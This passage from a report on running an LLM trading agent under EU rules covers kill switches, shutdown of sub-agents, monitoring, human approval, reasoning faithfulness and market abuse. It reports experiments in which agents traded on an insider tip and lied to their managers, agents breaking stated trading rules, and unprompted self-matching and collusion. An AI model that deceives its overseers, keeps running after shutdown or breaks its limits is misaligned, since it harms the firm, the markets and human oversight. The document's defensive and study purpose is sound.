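Article 12 requires a kill function, which lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all venues. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. This is another reason to give the agent its own identity.

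Cancelling orders is not enough to stop the example agent. Suppose a risk manager uses the kill function to cancel the agent's eight open orders. The agent's program is still running, so the model next receives a result showing that the orders are no longer open. It may treat them as failed and request them again. Even if the firm ends that run, the scheduler will start another.

Some agents also start sub-agents, which are additional runs of a model that each handle part of a task. If sub-agents run as separate programs, they may keep running after the main agent is shut down, with access to the same tools. The firm therefore needs a list of everything the agent has started, and its code should ensure that no sub-agent keeps running after the main agent stops or has wider permissions than the main agent.

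The PRA expects more of the banks and large investment firms it supervises. Their "kill-switch" controls must stop trading or block access, and trading can resume only after a person intervenes. Firms need both manual and automatic versions. They must decide in advance what happens to outstanding orders, and periodically check how quickly the procedure works. An EU firm would be wise to apply the same standard to an agent.

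The order of the steps matters. For the example agent, the firm could:

1. Block new orders from the agent at the firm's own gateway.
2. Cancel its open orders on every venue.
3. Stop the scheduler, the agent's program and any sub-agents.
4. Withdraw its credentials for all other tools.
5. Check with brokers and venues which orders traded before the cancellation.

If the firm cancelled open orders before blocking new ones, the agent could send more before the block took effect. None of these steps should require the model to do anything. Wang and Saxena found that TradingAgents, a popular open-source design, typically took more than four minutes to reach a decision even in its fastest configuration. A message telling such an agent to stop might have no effect until it had finished its current decision, and the model might misunderstand the message.

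### Managing the positions left behind

After the agent stops, the firm still owns whatever the agent bought. If the example agent held €400,000 in each of its 40 stocks, the firm would have €16 million of shares with nothing managing them, and a 3% fall in the market would cost it €480,000. The agent may also have stopped partway through a plan, for example after selling one company's shares but before buying another's.

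Article 14 requires the firm to be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading, and to have another way to manage its outstanding orders and positions. Its plans must cover the loss of outside suppliers, which for the example agent includes the company that runs the model. The firm must review and test these arrangements every year.

Selling all of an agent's holdings at once can make a falling market worse. Wang and Saxena simulated a crash that lowered a share's price by 9.2% without any agents. With 400 agents making decisions like those of a DeepSeek model, the price fell 17.3%. When the researchers halted each agent after it lost 3% of a full position, the fall returned to 9.2%. Automatically selling an agent's shares at the same 3% loss caused the price to fall by more than half in 400 of 450 simulations, across several models and types of shock, because each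 sale pushed other agents past their own loss limits.

In the simulation, hundreds of agents held the same thinly traded share. One firm selling €400,000 of a very large company's shares would have far less effect. It still makes sense for the example firm to stop the agent first and let a person decide what to sell, because a fault in the agent is not in itself a reason to sell the shares.

The run-down plan should name that person and a deputy, and give them a conventional execution algorithm the firm has already tested. In a hypothetical example, €20 million of each share trades every day and the firm limits its own sales to 1% of that. It could sell €200,000 of each share a day, so it would need two days to sell the whole portfolio. The person in charge could sell the riskiest holdings first or keep some holdings.

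A realistic drill would stop the agent without warning in the test environment, ideally while it had open orders and a half-finished trade. Staff would measure how long it took to block new orders, cancel the open ones and produce a correct list of holdings from the broker's records. They should then try to manage those holdings without the agent, since a missing password or an untrained deputy may not be discovered until then.

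After a shutdown, the agent's stored notes may describe orders that the firm has since cancelled or shares it has since sold, and they may contain the mistake that caused the shutdown. Before the authorised person restarts the agent, the firm should correct the notes against the broker's records and remove any it cannot verify.

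## Monitoring a live agent and recording its decisions

Pre-trade controls don't stop a normal-sized order that an agent places because it misread a news story. The firm needs people who can notice such orders while the agent is trading, and records they can use afterwards to work out what went wrong. RTS 6 has detailed rules on monitoring, but its rules on records cover orders much more thoroughly than the reasons for them.

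### Watching the agent in real time

Article 16 of RTS 6 requires an investment firm to monitor all its algorithmic trading for signs of disorder while it is sending orders. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk function must do this. The European Commission allows an outside company to do the independent monitoring if it can challenge the trader and does not report to them. ESMA does not regard the head of a trading desk as independent of the desk's traders, and it considers that an IT department lacks the powers and tools to challenge them. The engineers who built the example agent may watch it too, but they cannot replace the risk function. Regulators and trading venues must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times.

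The monitoring system must generate an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. Staff must then act as soon as possible, withdrawing from the market in an orderly way if necessary. Nobody can read a news story and the agent's reasoning in five seconds, so the alerts must rely on what code can measure.

Alerts must help staff identify "unanticipated" trading, so the firm must first decide what it anticipates. Suppose the example agent normally sends 48 orders in an 8.5-hour day, or about 5.6 an hour. (These figures are invented.) If the orders arrived independently, an hour with 15 or more would occur about once in 150 trading days, so an alert at 15 would rarely be false. But news tends to cluster, so the firm should expect more false alerts when many companies report results. Code can also raise an alert when an order follows a failed portfolio query, when a reply comes from an unexpected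 model version, or when the agent stops trading.

Under Article 17, the firm must continuously monitor its market and credit risk after trades take place. It must also reconcile its trading logs with records from venues, brokers and clearing firms, and do so in real time if they supply those records in real time.

The firm should also compare the agent's stored notes with the broker's records, because the notes can be wrong even when the firm's log is right. Suppose the agent orders the sale of 1,000 shares in the lift manufacturer but only 700 sell. The firm's log and the broker's records both show 700, so the ordinary reconciliation finds no error. If the agent's note shows 1,000, its next decision starts from the wrong figure. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that had planted faults in an agent's books and then reconciled them with outside records, so there is little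 evidence on how many errors this comparison would catch.

### What staff have to understand

Article 3 requires the firm to have enough staff with technical knowledge of its algorithms and strategies, how to monitor and test both, and its legal obligations. The firm must keep their skills up to date. An experienced share trader may know nothing about prompt injection or how a small edit to the instructions can change an agent's orders, so the trader in charge of the example agent would probably need new training.

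Article 2 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms operate. They must stay in continuous contact with people who know the technical details. Unless they can use the kill function themselves, they must also be able at all times to reach someone who can.

ESMA infers from Article 2 that trading algorithms "should be explainable" and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. This goes further than the article, which does not mention explanations of individual trades. A compliance officer could quickly learn that the model receives text and requests tools, and that the firm's code checks each order, but still be unable to explain why the agent sold 1,000 shares instead of 500.

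ESMA probably requires a firm to be able to explain its system in general and to give a reasonable account of a particular trade when a supervisor asks. It is less likely to require a complete explanation of every order, since probably no firm that trades with a large language model could provide one. ESMA also advises firms on setting limits for signals from generative AI, which suggests it expects some firms to use them.

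### Whether human approval catches errors

A firm that has a person approve each order is still subject to the algorithmic trading rules, but the approval might prevent errors. At three minutes each, reviewing 200 decisions a day would take ten hours, which is longer than the trading day, so the firm would need at least two approvers. Decisions also arrive unevenly. If ten came at once after a surprise interest rate cut, a single approver would need half an hour to review them all, and the price might have moved by then.

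Three minutes is not long for a proper check. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) found recurring errors in models' investment reasoning, including inconsistent data, misread financial figures and wrong calculations. The text was more plausible than accurate. An approver who reads only the agent's reasoning could miss all of these errors, so they need to check the figures against the company's announcement.

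People also tend to rely too much on automated advice (automation bias). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The researchers had made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than a firm would tolerate in a trading agent. In an experiment described by the EU Policy Lab (2025), recruitment and banking professionals followed an AI system's advice equally often whether or not it was designed to be fair.

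Other evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the outcome. In a randomised trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists overseeing a model noticed most of its false statements. A trader accountable for losses is more like those cardiologists than like the online workers.

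But the cardiologists were not approving hundreds of requests a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers supervised a programming agent. Each tester saw one clearly dangerous command among routine requests for approval, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most approval requests with an automatic check, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so traders might do better. The decline is still worrying for a firm that wants 200 approvals a day.

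*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared reviewing every action with reviewing only exceptions. Participants supervised an assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Those who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. Others reviewed only the ten actions that a model had escalated, which included all seven, and blocked 53.9%. A third group wrote their own rules in advance and blocked only about 40%, mostly because they chose to be asked about these actions and then approved them. Fewer requests did not make people more careful, though 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone.

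The table applies such rates to the example agent and assumes that one decision in 1,000, or 50 a year, is faulty. The 14% and 60% catch rates for approving every decision are rounded from Anthropic's and Yan's experiments. The other figures are invented.

| Method | Decisions reviewed a day | Staff time a day | Faulty decisions stopped a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every decision | 200 | 10 hours, at 3 minutes each | 7 if approvers catch 14%; 30 if they catch 60% |
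| Approve exceptions | 20 | 2 hours, at 6 minutes each | 18 if the exceptions include 60% of the faults and approvers catch 60% of those |
| Check a random sample afterwards | 10 | 1 hour, at 6 minutes each | None; the sample would contain two or three of the 50 |

Having a person approve every order stops the most errors if approvers stay attentive, but if they don't, it stops fewer than having them approve only the exceptions. The firm can test whether approvers are attentive by planting faulty orders in the approval queue, with code that cancels those orders even if the approver accepts them. If an approver catches only three of 20 planted orders, the firm should not count approval as an effective control.

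For most firms, approving only exceptions is probably the better choice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft argued for escalating only actions that are uncertain or have a large impact. For the example agent, exceptions might include large orders, conflicting reports about a company, and trades based on a single source. The consensus also cites Google DeepMind's warning about attacks that show a reviewer a harmless-looking summary. The approver should therefore see the original passage beside the order, not just the agent's summary of it.

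Checking a random sample of decisions afterwards cannot stop a bad order, but it can find faults that the exception rules miss. If a fault affects one decision in 20, ten random checks a day have a 92% chance of including at least one affected decision within five trading days (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The sample should include decisions not to trade, since the agent can also err by keeping a holding it should have sold. A firm can also have another language model read the logs and flag suspicious decisions, but that model will make mistakes too, so it should supplement the human checks rather than replace them.

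### Whether the agent's written reasoning explains its orders

The reasoning that the agent wrote before selling shares in the lift manufacturer may leave out something that influenced the model, such as an analyst's rating in the news report. One study covered by *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found that models largely copied whatever rating a report contained, even a fake one.

A model's stated reasoning is faithful if it mentions what influenced the answer. To test this, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a professor's supposed opinion. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

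*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on training and model family than on size. By a keyword count, models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of cases in their "thinking" text, the working they produce before an answer, but in only about 28.6% in the answer itself. A firm that stores only the final answer may therefore lose the more informative part. Some suppliers of hosted models show customers only a summary of the thinking text, so the firm should check what it will receive before choosing a model.

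These percentages are imprecise. Young reports that three ways of grading the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Exam questions with planted hints are also quite unlike trading decisions.

A test with financial data gave similarly poor results. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) had four small open models predict bankruptcies, loan repayments and licence expiries from tables of figures. They measured how each figure affected a model's predictions, then asked the model whether the effect was positive, negative or neutral. On average, the models' answers matched the measurements for 25% to 57% of the figures, depending on the model and the wording of the question. Guessing would have matched 33%. They asked about each figure's effect in general, not about individual predictions. Larger models may also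 do better.

Other researchers object that the hint test is too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, because a model may give a true but incomplete account of how it reached its answer. Young also cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that reasoning text can be very useful for monitoring even if it does not fully match the model's internal computation.

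The objection is convincing for investigations. If the agent wrote that the lift manufacturer had raised its forecast when the announcement said the opposite, an investigator would have a good idea where to look. But the text is much weaker evidence that nothing else influenced the order. A firm should therefore use the agent's reasoning to find problems, but not to rule them out.

The firm can test a suspected cause of a decision by changing it and rerunning the agent, as in the tests before launch. Suppose the agent sells in 18 of 20 reruns when the report includes the analyst's rating, and in 4 of 20 when it doesn't. The rating clearly influenced the decision, whether or not the agent mentioned it. This test gives a supervisor a better explanation than the agent's own text, but the firm can run it only if it has kept everything the agent read.

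### A usable record of each decision

The table shows what the firm should record for the sale of the lift manufacturer's shares. The last column compares this with the order records required by Article 28 and Annex II of RTS 6.

| Part of the record | What the firm keeps | Included in the RTS 6 format? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and the settings sent with each request | No |
| Prompt | The standing instructions, date and stored notes, in full | No |
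| Retrieved text | The news report and announcement as the model received them, with their sources, publication times and arrival times | No |
| Tool calls | Every request, result, error and retry | No |
| Outputs | All the reasoning text supplied and the order request | Only the details of the order |
| Order identifiers | The firm's and the venue's order numbers, and the algorithm's code | Yes |
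| Control results | Every warning or block, and what happened next | No, though the format covers rejections by the venue |
| Approver | Who approved the order, when, and what the screen showed | Only if that person counts as responsible for the decision or its execution |

Article 28 applies only to firms that engage in high-frequency trading, which must record each order immediately and keep the record for five years. Other EU firms have a general duty to keep order records for the same period. The high-frequency format has one field for the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision and another for the person or algorithm responsible for execution. The example agent does both jobs, so its identifying code would go in both fields.

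Human approval makes these fields harder to complete. If a trader approves the agent's order with a click, the firm has to decide whether the trader or the agent was primarily responsible. If it names the trader, the official record could omit the agent entirely, so the firm's own record should always name both. Giving each authorised version of the agent its own code would also help a supervisor tell which version sent an order.

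In the US, SEC Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers either to store electronic records so that nobody can overwrite them, or to keep an audit trail that can recreate anything altered or deleted. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* points out that the rule does not settle whether prompts, retrieved text and reasoning count as records that firms must keep. FINRA advises firms to log prompts and outputs, but its advice is not binding. The EU's AI Act requires certain logs to be kept for at least six months, but only for high-risk systems, which do not include trading algorithms.

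The example firm's American affiliate receives only the finished order, while the prompts and reasoning remain with the EU firm. Before an examiner asks for this material, the affiliate should obtain the right to see it.

Storage costs too little to justify keeping less. If each decision produced 300 kilobytes of text (an invented figure), a year's 50,000 decisions would take up 15 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The firm must still protect any personal or confidential information in the logs.

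Code outside the agent must write the record, and the agent must not be able to edit it. The code should also record which stored notes the agent received for each decision. Suppose a false report about the lift manufacturer produces a note on Monday, and that note leads to purchases on Wednesday and Friday. If losses appear the following week, an investigator who finds the report can use the record to identify both purchases and leave unrelated trades alone. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* checked whether studies recorded five elements of a decision: inputs, reasoning, the link from order to intent, model version and human intervention. The best studies recorded three, and none recorded enough to reconstruct a decision fully.

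People also have to be able to read the record. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described giving up on agents' logs and reasoning because of fatigue, time pressure or too much information. The firm should use ordinary code to generate a short summary at the top of the record. The summary should show the order, the sources, any failed tools and the approver, and link to the full text.

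### What an exact replay would need

A firm can replay a decision by feeding the model's recorded replies through the firm's own code again, which shows whether the order tool and controls worked correctly. This should give the same result every time, and it still works after the supplier withdraws the model. The firm can also rerun the model itself, which shows what the agent tends to do in that situation, but not necessarily what it did on the day.

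An exact replay would need the same model weights, prompt, settings and random draws, and hardware and software that do the arithmetic in the same way. Every tool would also have to return the same results. As with repeated tests, only a firm that runs the model on its own computers can come close to an exact replay.

A firm that compares only an agent's final decisions across repeated runs can miss differences in the actions it took. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analyses 2,957 recorded runs of agents on invented compliance and data-checking tasks. In one set of 50 data-checking cases, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs in 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, all three runs ended with the decision to quarantine a faulty record, but only one included a request to alert a person.

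A firm that reports that a decision "replayed successfully" should also state how many times it reran the decision, because fewer reruns are less likely to reveal inconsistent answers. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, three independent runs will all agree 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), and eight will all agree only 43%.

Khatchadourian's logs also had flaws that a trading firm should avoid. Some showed a temperature of zero although the program had not sent that setting to the supplier. When the program could not find a valid decision in the model's reply, it filled in a default, and the logs did not distinguish these defaults from the model's answers. In a trading system, this could make a software default look like the agent's choice.

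When a rerun takes a different path, the model may request something that is missing from the saved results, such as another company's filing. The firm has to decide in advance whether to stop the replay, return an error or retrieve the document as it stood on the original date.

Article 13 of RTS 6 requires a firm's market abuse surveillance system to be able to replay orders and transactions, but RTS 6 does not require the firm to reproduce a model's reasoning. An EU firm can therefore use a hosted model even if it cannot replay the model exactly. It should rerun disputed decisions promptly, while the supplier still offers the same version, and keep the results with the original record.

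## Preventing insider dealing, manipulation and collusion

A trade can be illegal even if it is small, fairly priced and within every limit. Insider dealing means trading on price-sensitive information that is not yet public. If the example agent reads about a secret merger and buys €50,000 of shares, the order still passes the pre-trade controls. Manipulation means misleading other investors about supply, demand or price, for example by spoofing, which is placing orders while intending to cancel them before they trade. Traders collude when they hold back from competing to share a larger profit.

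### How the law treats intent

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation (MAR) prohibits insider dealing and manipulation, and the UK has kept its own version. Article 12 defines manipulation largely by its effect, so an order can be manipulative if it gives, or is likely to give, a misleading signal about a share's supply, demand or price. The regulator does not have to prove that anyone meant to mislead. The firm's only defence is that it had a legitimate reason for the order and followed a market practice that the regulator accepts.

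Insider dealing under Article 8 has two elements, possessing inside information and using it. Poelzig and Dittrich (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and EU Insider Regulation*, explain that the law presumes use from possession. A person who trades shares while possessing inside information about them must show that the information played no part in the trade. Research based on public data does not count as inside information, however costly it is to produce. An agent may therefore lawfully infer from filings and satellite images that a merger is likely.

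Criminal law is narrower. EU countries don't have to make market abuse a crime unless it is serious and intentional, and the UK's criminal offence of insider dealing applies only to individuals.

US fraud and manipulation law generally requires scienter, meaning an intention to deceive, though most federal courts also accept recklessness. For futures, spoofing requires an intention to cancel the order before it trades. The main rule against insider trading, the SEC's Rule 10b-5, is a general ban on fraud that does not mention insider trading. *Artificial Insider* (Manabat, 2026) traces how the SEC and the courts based the prohibition on duties of trust. A company insider must disclose inside information or abstain from trading. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1997, an outsider also commits fraud by trading on information in breach of a duty to its source.

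American courts have disagreed about how closely the information must be connected to the trade. Business Law Today's *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era* describes one appeal court's compromise, which required the trader to have used the information but allowed a strong inference of use from possession. In 2000, the SEC adopted Rule 10b5-1, under which being aware of the information when trading is generally enough.

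Collusion falls mainly under competition law, which prohibits agreements and coordination between firms. If two programs each learn to compete less aggressively without communicating, there may be no agreement to prohibit.

### Whose mind counts when an agent chose the trade

Suppose the example agent trades on a secret that nobody on the trading desk knew. Some American lawyers doubt that anyone then had the required state of mind. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* points out that a company's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees, and that an AI system has no intent in the usual legal sense. A court would struggle to establish what the agent intended even if it treated the agent as a person. Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) summarises an article by Joe Hall, who sees the same difficulty for manipulation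 because the law has always assumed an actor who means to mislead the market.

Before LLM agents existed, Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021) argued in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* that opaque, self-learning trading programs can undermine market abuse laws that depend on intent and causation. If they are right, a firm could keep the profits of an illegal trade as long as its staff knew little about what its agent was reading.

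Other scholars would avoid this result by attributing the agent's conduct to people or firms. According to the law firm Jones Walker, Gervais and Nay call AI systems "phantom agents" because they affect legal rights but cannot themselves be responsible. Gervais and Nay would instead hold developers, integrators, deployers and users responsible. For the example agent, the obvious candidate is the firm, because the firm, not the model's supplier, decided what the agent could read and gave it an order tool.

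Poelzig and Dittrich argue that, under EU law, a firm possesses inside information once its AI system has processed it as an input, whether or not any employee saw it. The presumption of use would then make the firm liable for almost any trade in the shares concerned. To avoid punishing careful firms, they would extend a defence in Article 9(1) of MAR, which protects companies that took effective measures to keep inside information away from the employees who trade. The extended defence would cover a firm that used strict access controls and continuous monitoring to stop its agent from obtaining or using such information.

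No court appears to have applied this proposal to an AI system, but it is the most practical of these answers because it gives the firm a reason to control what the agent reads, which is much easier than proving what the agent "intended". The American recklessness standard could have a similar effect, since a compliance officer who knew that the agent could open merger documents and did nothing would struggle to justify that.

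The closest American defence, in Rule 10b5-1, is hard to apply to agents. It protects a firm that had reasonable policies against insider trading if the individual who made the investment decision was unaware of the inside information. Because no individual made the example agent's decision, a court might find either that the firm meets this condition or that the defence is unavailable.

The EU presumption may also have limits. In January 2026, an adviser to the EU's top court concluded that a bank does not commit insider dealing merely by executing a client's share sale. Beaver (2026) reports in *Insider Trading Presumption Challenged By EU Adviser* that regulators would have to show that the bank held inside information and acted outside the professional standards expected of it. The opinion does not bind the court, and it would help a broker that executed an agent's order more than the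 firm whose agent chose the trade.

### Surveillance under Article 13

Article 13 of RTS 6 requires a firm to monitor all trading through its systems, including its clients' trading, for signs of manipulation. The surveillance system must be automated and cover every order the firm submits. It must produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by its end if part of the process is manual. Staff cross-check suspicious activity against the firm's other trading and refer possible breaches to the compliance function, which decides whether to send the regulator a suspicious transaction or order report.

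At least once a year, the firm must review whether the system still suits its trading and minimises both missed cases and false alerts. These aims conflict. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on simulated trading. The detector caught all 2,400 test sessions of a type of manipulation it had been trained on, but also flagged 15 of 100 sessions of a large, legitimate market maker (a trader that continuously offers to buy and sell).

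A firm might use a language model to sort the alerts. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four current models on 900 invented trading records covering five kinds of manipulation. Replacing revealing account names with neutral ones lowered the models' detection scores by 8 to 18 percentage points, so the models had relied partly on the names. A conventional detector trained on the same evidence did better than the models. In another test, Claude Fable more often accepted orders that broke the simulator's rules when it also saw the trader's justification, although instructing it to check each rule reduced these errors. A reviewer, human or model, should therefore assess the example agent's orders before reading its reasons for them.

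Article 13 concerns manipulation. Another part of MAR also requires firms to detect and report suspected insider dealing, but systems that examine orders are poorly suited to finding it. A purchase based on inside information looks the same as one based on a newspaper article, so the evidence is in what the agent read.

### An internal message about a merger

In this invented case, a colleague advising on a takeover posts in the wrong channel on Monday morning, revealing that a rival will bid for the lift manufacturer on Thursday. The example agent is allowed to read that channel, and at its next decision it buys 1,000 shares at €50. On Thursday the price rises to €64, and the firm makes a profit of €14,000.

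On Tuesday morning, the surveillance system has one ordinary purchase to examine and no sign of manipulation. If the firm also checks which of its trades came shortly before major announcements, it will find the purchase on Friday. The decision record will show that the agent had read the message, and the firm will probably have to report its own trade.

The agent could break the law without buying anything. Cancelling an open sell order because of the message would be insider dealing under MAR, though continuing to hold the shares would not. But the agent might store a note that a bid is coming, which would carry the secret into its later decisions. It might also search the news for the two companies' names together, which could reveal the secret to an outside supplier.

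The firm's position is harder if the agent would have bought the shares anyway. Poelzig and Dittrich consider it virtually impossible to reconstruct an opaque system's decision and so prove that it did not use the information. But the firm can test the message's effect by rerunning the agent with and without it. If the agent bought in 17 of 20 runs with the message and 16 of 20 without it, the message probably made little difference. That is better evidence than most human traders could offer about their own motives. It is still uncertain whether a court would accept it, particularly as 20 runs could easily miss a modest effect.

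### Experiments with an insider tip

In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, gave a GPT-4 agent a simulated portfolio to manage. In Manabat's account, the agent's manager emailed it to say that the company needed better results, the agent looked for promising trades but found none, and it read a forecast of a market downturn. An employee then told it about a pending merger and warned that trading on the information was not allowed. In some runs the agent traded anyway, hid the reason from its manager, and kept up the deception when asked directly. It usually acknowledged in its private reasoning that the trade was wrong.

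GPT-4 is now an old model, but in *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran the scenario on seven open-weight models. They compared a single agent with a team of three, in which one member gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and the third decided and reported to management. They combined four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, with five kinds of pressure, and ran each combination 100 times. The public information supported holding the shares, and no instruction told the agents to use the tip or hide it.

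Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs and teams in 68.2%. In both settings, about nine in ten of those trades led to a misleading report, and the agents nearly always repeated the deception when questioned. Single agents traded and kept up the deception in 31.0% of runs, and teams in 62.2%. Dividing the work between agents therefore does not make insider dealing less likely, though a firm might do it to protect its order tool from hostile text. The agent that reads the inside information should not be able to pass it on in free text.

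Ethical instructions did not reliably prevent misconduct. When the scenario threatened the organisation's survival, teams with ethical instructions still made insider trades and persisted in deception in 80% of runs, 71 percentage points more often than single agents. Training the models on general examples of honesty, none involving insider trading, worked better. It reduced the share of team runs with an insider trade from 68% to 37%, and the share with persistent deception from 62% to 30%. A further stage of training cut persistent deception by teams to 15%, but did not improve every case. A firm that uses a hosted model usually cannot retrain it in this way.

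Manabat raises the objection that researchers designed such experiments to produce misconduct. Even then, the models misbehaved inconsistently, and Manabat knew of no real case of insider trading by a misaligned AI system. Working under a threat to the firm's survival is also unusual.

But the extreme pressure explains only a small part of the single agents' results. They traded on the tip in 41.5% of runs under the threat to survival, compared with an implied average of about 34% in the other four conditions, which varied the risk of detection or how firmly the agent had refused beforehand. The choice of models is a more serious limitation. All seven were open-weight, and none was among the strongest available in late 2026, so the rates may be a poor guide to how a firm's model would behave. The automated judge that classified the results may also have made mistakes.

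Newer models also break rules that they can state correctly. Luo and colleagues gave models simulated trading accounts and recorded every order the simulator blocked. On average, 8.9% of GPT-6 Astra's orders broke a rule or failed another check, such as having enough cash, compared with 11.5% for Claude Fable and 18.9% for Kimi K3. Astra's figure was lower partly because it placed no orders in about 42% of sessions. In one earlier run, a DeepSeek model noted that a price had risen 15.4%, well beyond the 10% daily limit, then tried to sell at that price and described the order as compliant. These rules covered matters such as price limits and resale, and a model might be less likely to commit a well-known crime like insider dealing.

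*I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested agents whose company's interests conflicted with ethical norms, whereas earlier tests mostly examined whether agents would act against their company. It found a gap in the models' training. Insider dealing creates the same conflict, because the illegal trade earns money for the agent's firm.

### Information barriers and instructions

An information barrier separates employees who hold secrets from those who trade. Manabat notes that banks designed these barriers for separate departments and formal communications, but teams now share many messaging platforms. For the example agent, the barrier consists mainly of access settings. Its account should not be able to open the channels, calendars or folders of anyone who works on deals. The firm's code should also refuse orders in any company on the firm's restricted list, which names the companies it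 holds inside information about.

The restricted list is itself sensitive. If the order tool returned "refused: pending merger", it would reveal to the agent the information the barrier was protecting. The tool should return the same brief refusal it uses for other blocked orders.

An instruction such as "never trade on inside information" works differently, because the model has to recognise such information and then follow the instruction. Invented figures illustrate the difference. Without a barrier, 20 secrets a year reach the agent, and it trades on 35% of them, roughly the rate for single agents in the Onyame experiment.

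| Protection | Secrets that reach the agent each year | Share it trades on | Illegal trades each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 35% | 7 |
| An instruction that halves the rate | 20 | 17.5% | 3.5 |
| A barrier that stops 19 of 20 secrets | 1 | 35% | 0.35 |
| Both | 1 | 17.5% | 0.175 |

The firm should use both the instruction and the barrier, but rely on the barrier. The barrier is also the kind of measure Article 9(1) was written for, while an instruction alone would be weak evidence that the firm took effective precautions.

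If inside information reaches an agent, the firm can stop the agent, remove the message that contained it, and restart the agent with notes saved before the message arrived. This isn't possible with an employee, who can't forget what they overheard, so compliance staff have to bar that employee from trading the shares. Even after restarting the agent, the firm should block its orders in those shares until the news is public, because a copy of the information may have survived in another tool.

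### Manipulation that nobody asked for

A trading program can learn to manipulate a market by trial and error. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes simulations in which a program trained only to maximise profit learned to spoof, provided it could place and cancel orders. LLM agents usually don't learn from thousands of their own trades, which may be why the evidence on them is milder.

Nandi and colleagues ran 1,680 simulated sessions with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The models had to either buy a set quantity cheaply or act as market makers, making a decision every minute for 12 minutes. Neither model triggered a conduct alert while buying. As market makers, they triggered alerts only for self-matches, in which the same account is on both sides of a trade, which can create a false impression of activity. Without any control on its orders, Sonnet matched with itself in 10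 of 30 sessions. A one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced this to 2 of 30. The same reminder cut Haiku's trading by about a fifth and had no detectable benefit, because Haiku rarely matched with itself even without it.

The example agent could make this mistake through two sensible decisions. In the morning it offers 1,000 shares in the lift manufacturer at €52, and the order stays open. In the afternoon, after good news, it decides to buy at up to €52 and may trade with its own earlier order. Under MAR, a lack of intent to mislead would not necessarily excuse the firm. In the US, FINRA generally accepts unintentional self-trades but expects firms to prevent a pattern of them from one algorithm. The firm's code can prevent self-trades by rejecting any order that would match one of the agent's open orders. In the simulations, controls that included this check eliminated self-trades, though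 their other limits contributed to a drop of about 15% in Sonnet's completed trading.

Once such a check is in place, a count of zero self-matches shows only that the check works. To learn whether the agent itself has improved, the firm has to count the self-matching orders the agent attempted.

### Collusion without an agreement

Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated trading programs that learned by trial and error and could not communicate, yet still came to compete less and earn more than rivals normally would. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that this happened in two ways. In some markets, the programs learned to punish any trader that competed harder, which made holding back worthwhile. This worked only if prices were not too efficient and the gap in information between traders was not too large. In other markets, the programs shared a learning bias that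 the researchers called "artificial stupidity". Random price movements made some aggressive trades look bad, so the programs abandoned them even though they would have been profitable on average.

The two cases produce similar profits but call for different remedies, because in the second nobody is enforcing anything. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) developed a way to tell them apart by copying a running market, forcing one trader in the copy to compete harder for one period, and comparing its rival's behavior in the copy and the original. In their simplified market, two competing traders each order 0.71 units per unit of the asset's value. Members of a cartel would each order 0.53 and earn 12.5% more.

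No LLM trader punished a rival unless the researchers had instructed it to. Some models traded as little as a cartel would, but mostly because they followed crude rules that ignored market conditions, and they earned no more than ordinary competitors. In a separate pricing game, GPT-5.2 was the only one of nine untrained agents that punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Tran and Yu warn that their markets were highly simplified and that they tested few of the strongest models, so the results do not rule out collusion by LLM agents.

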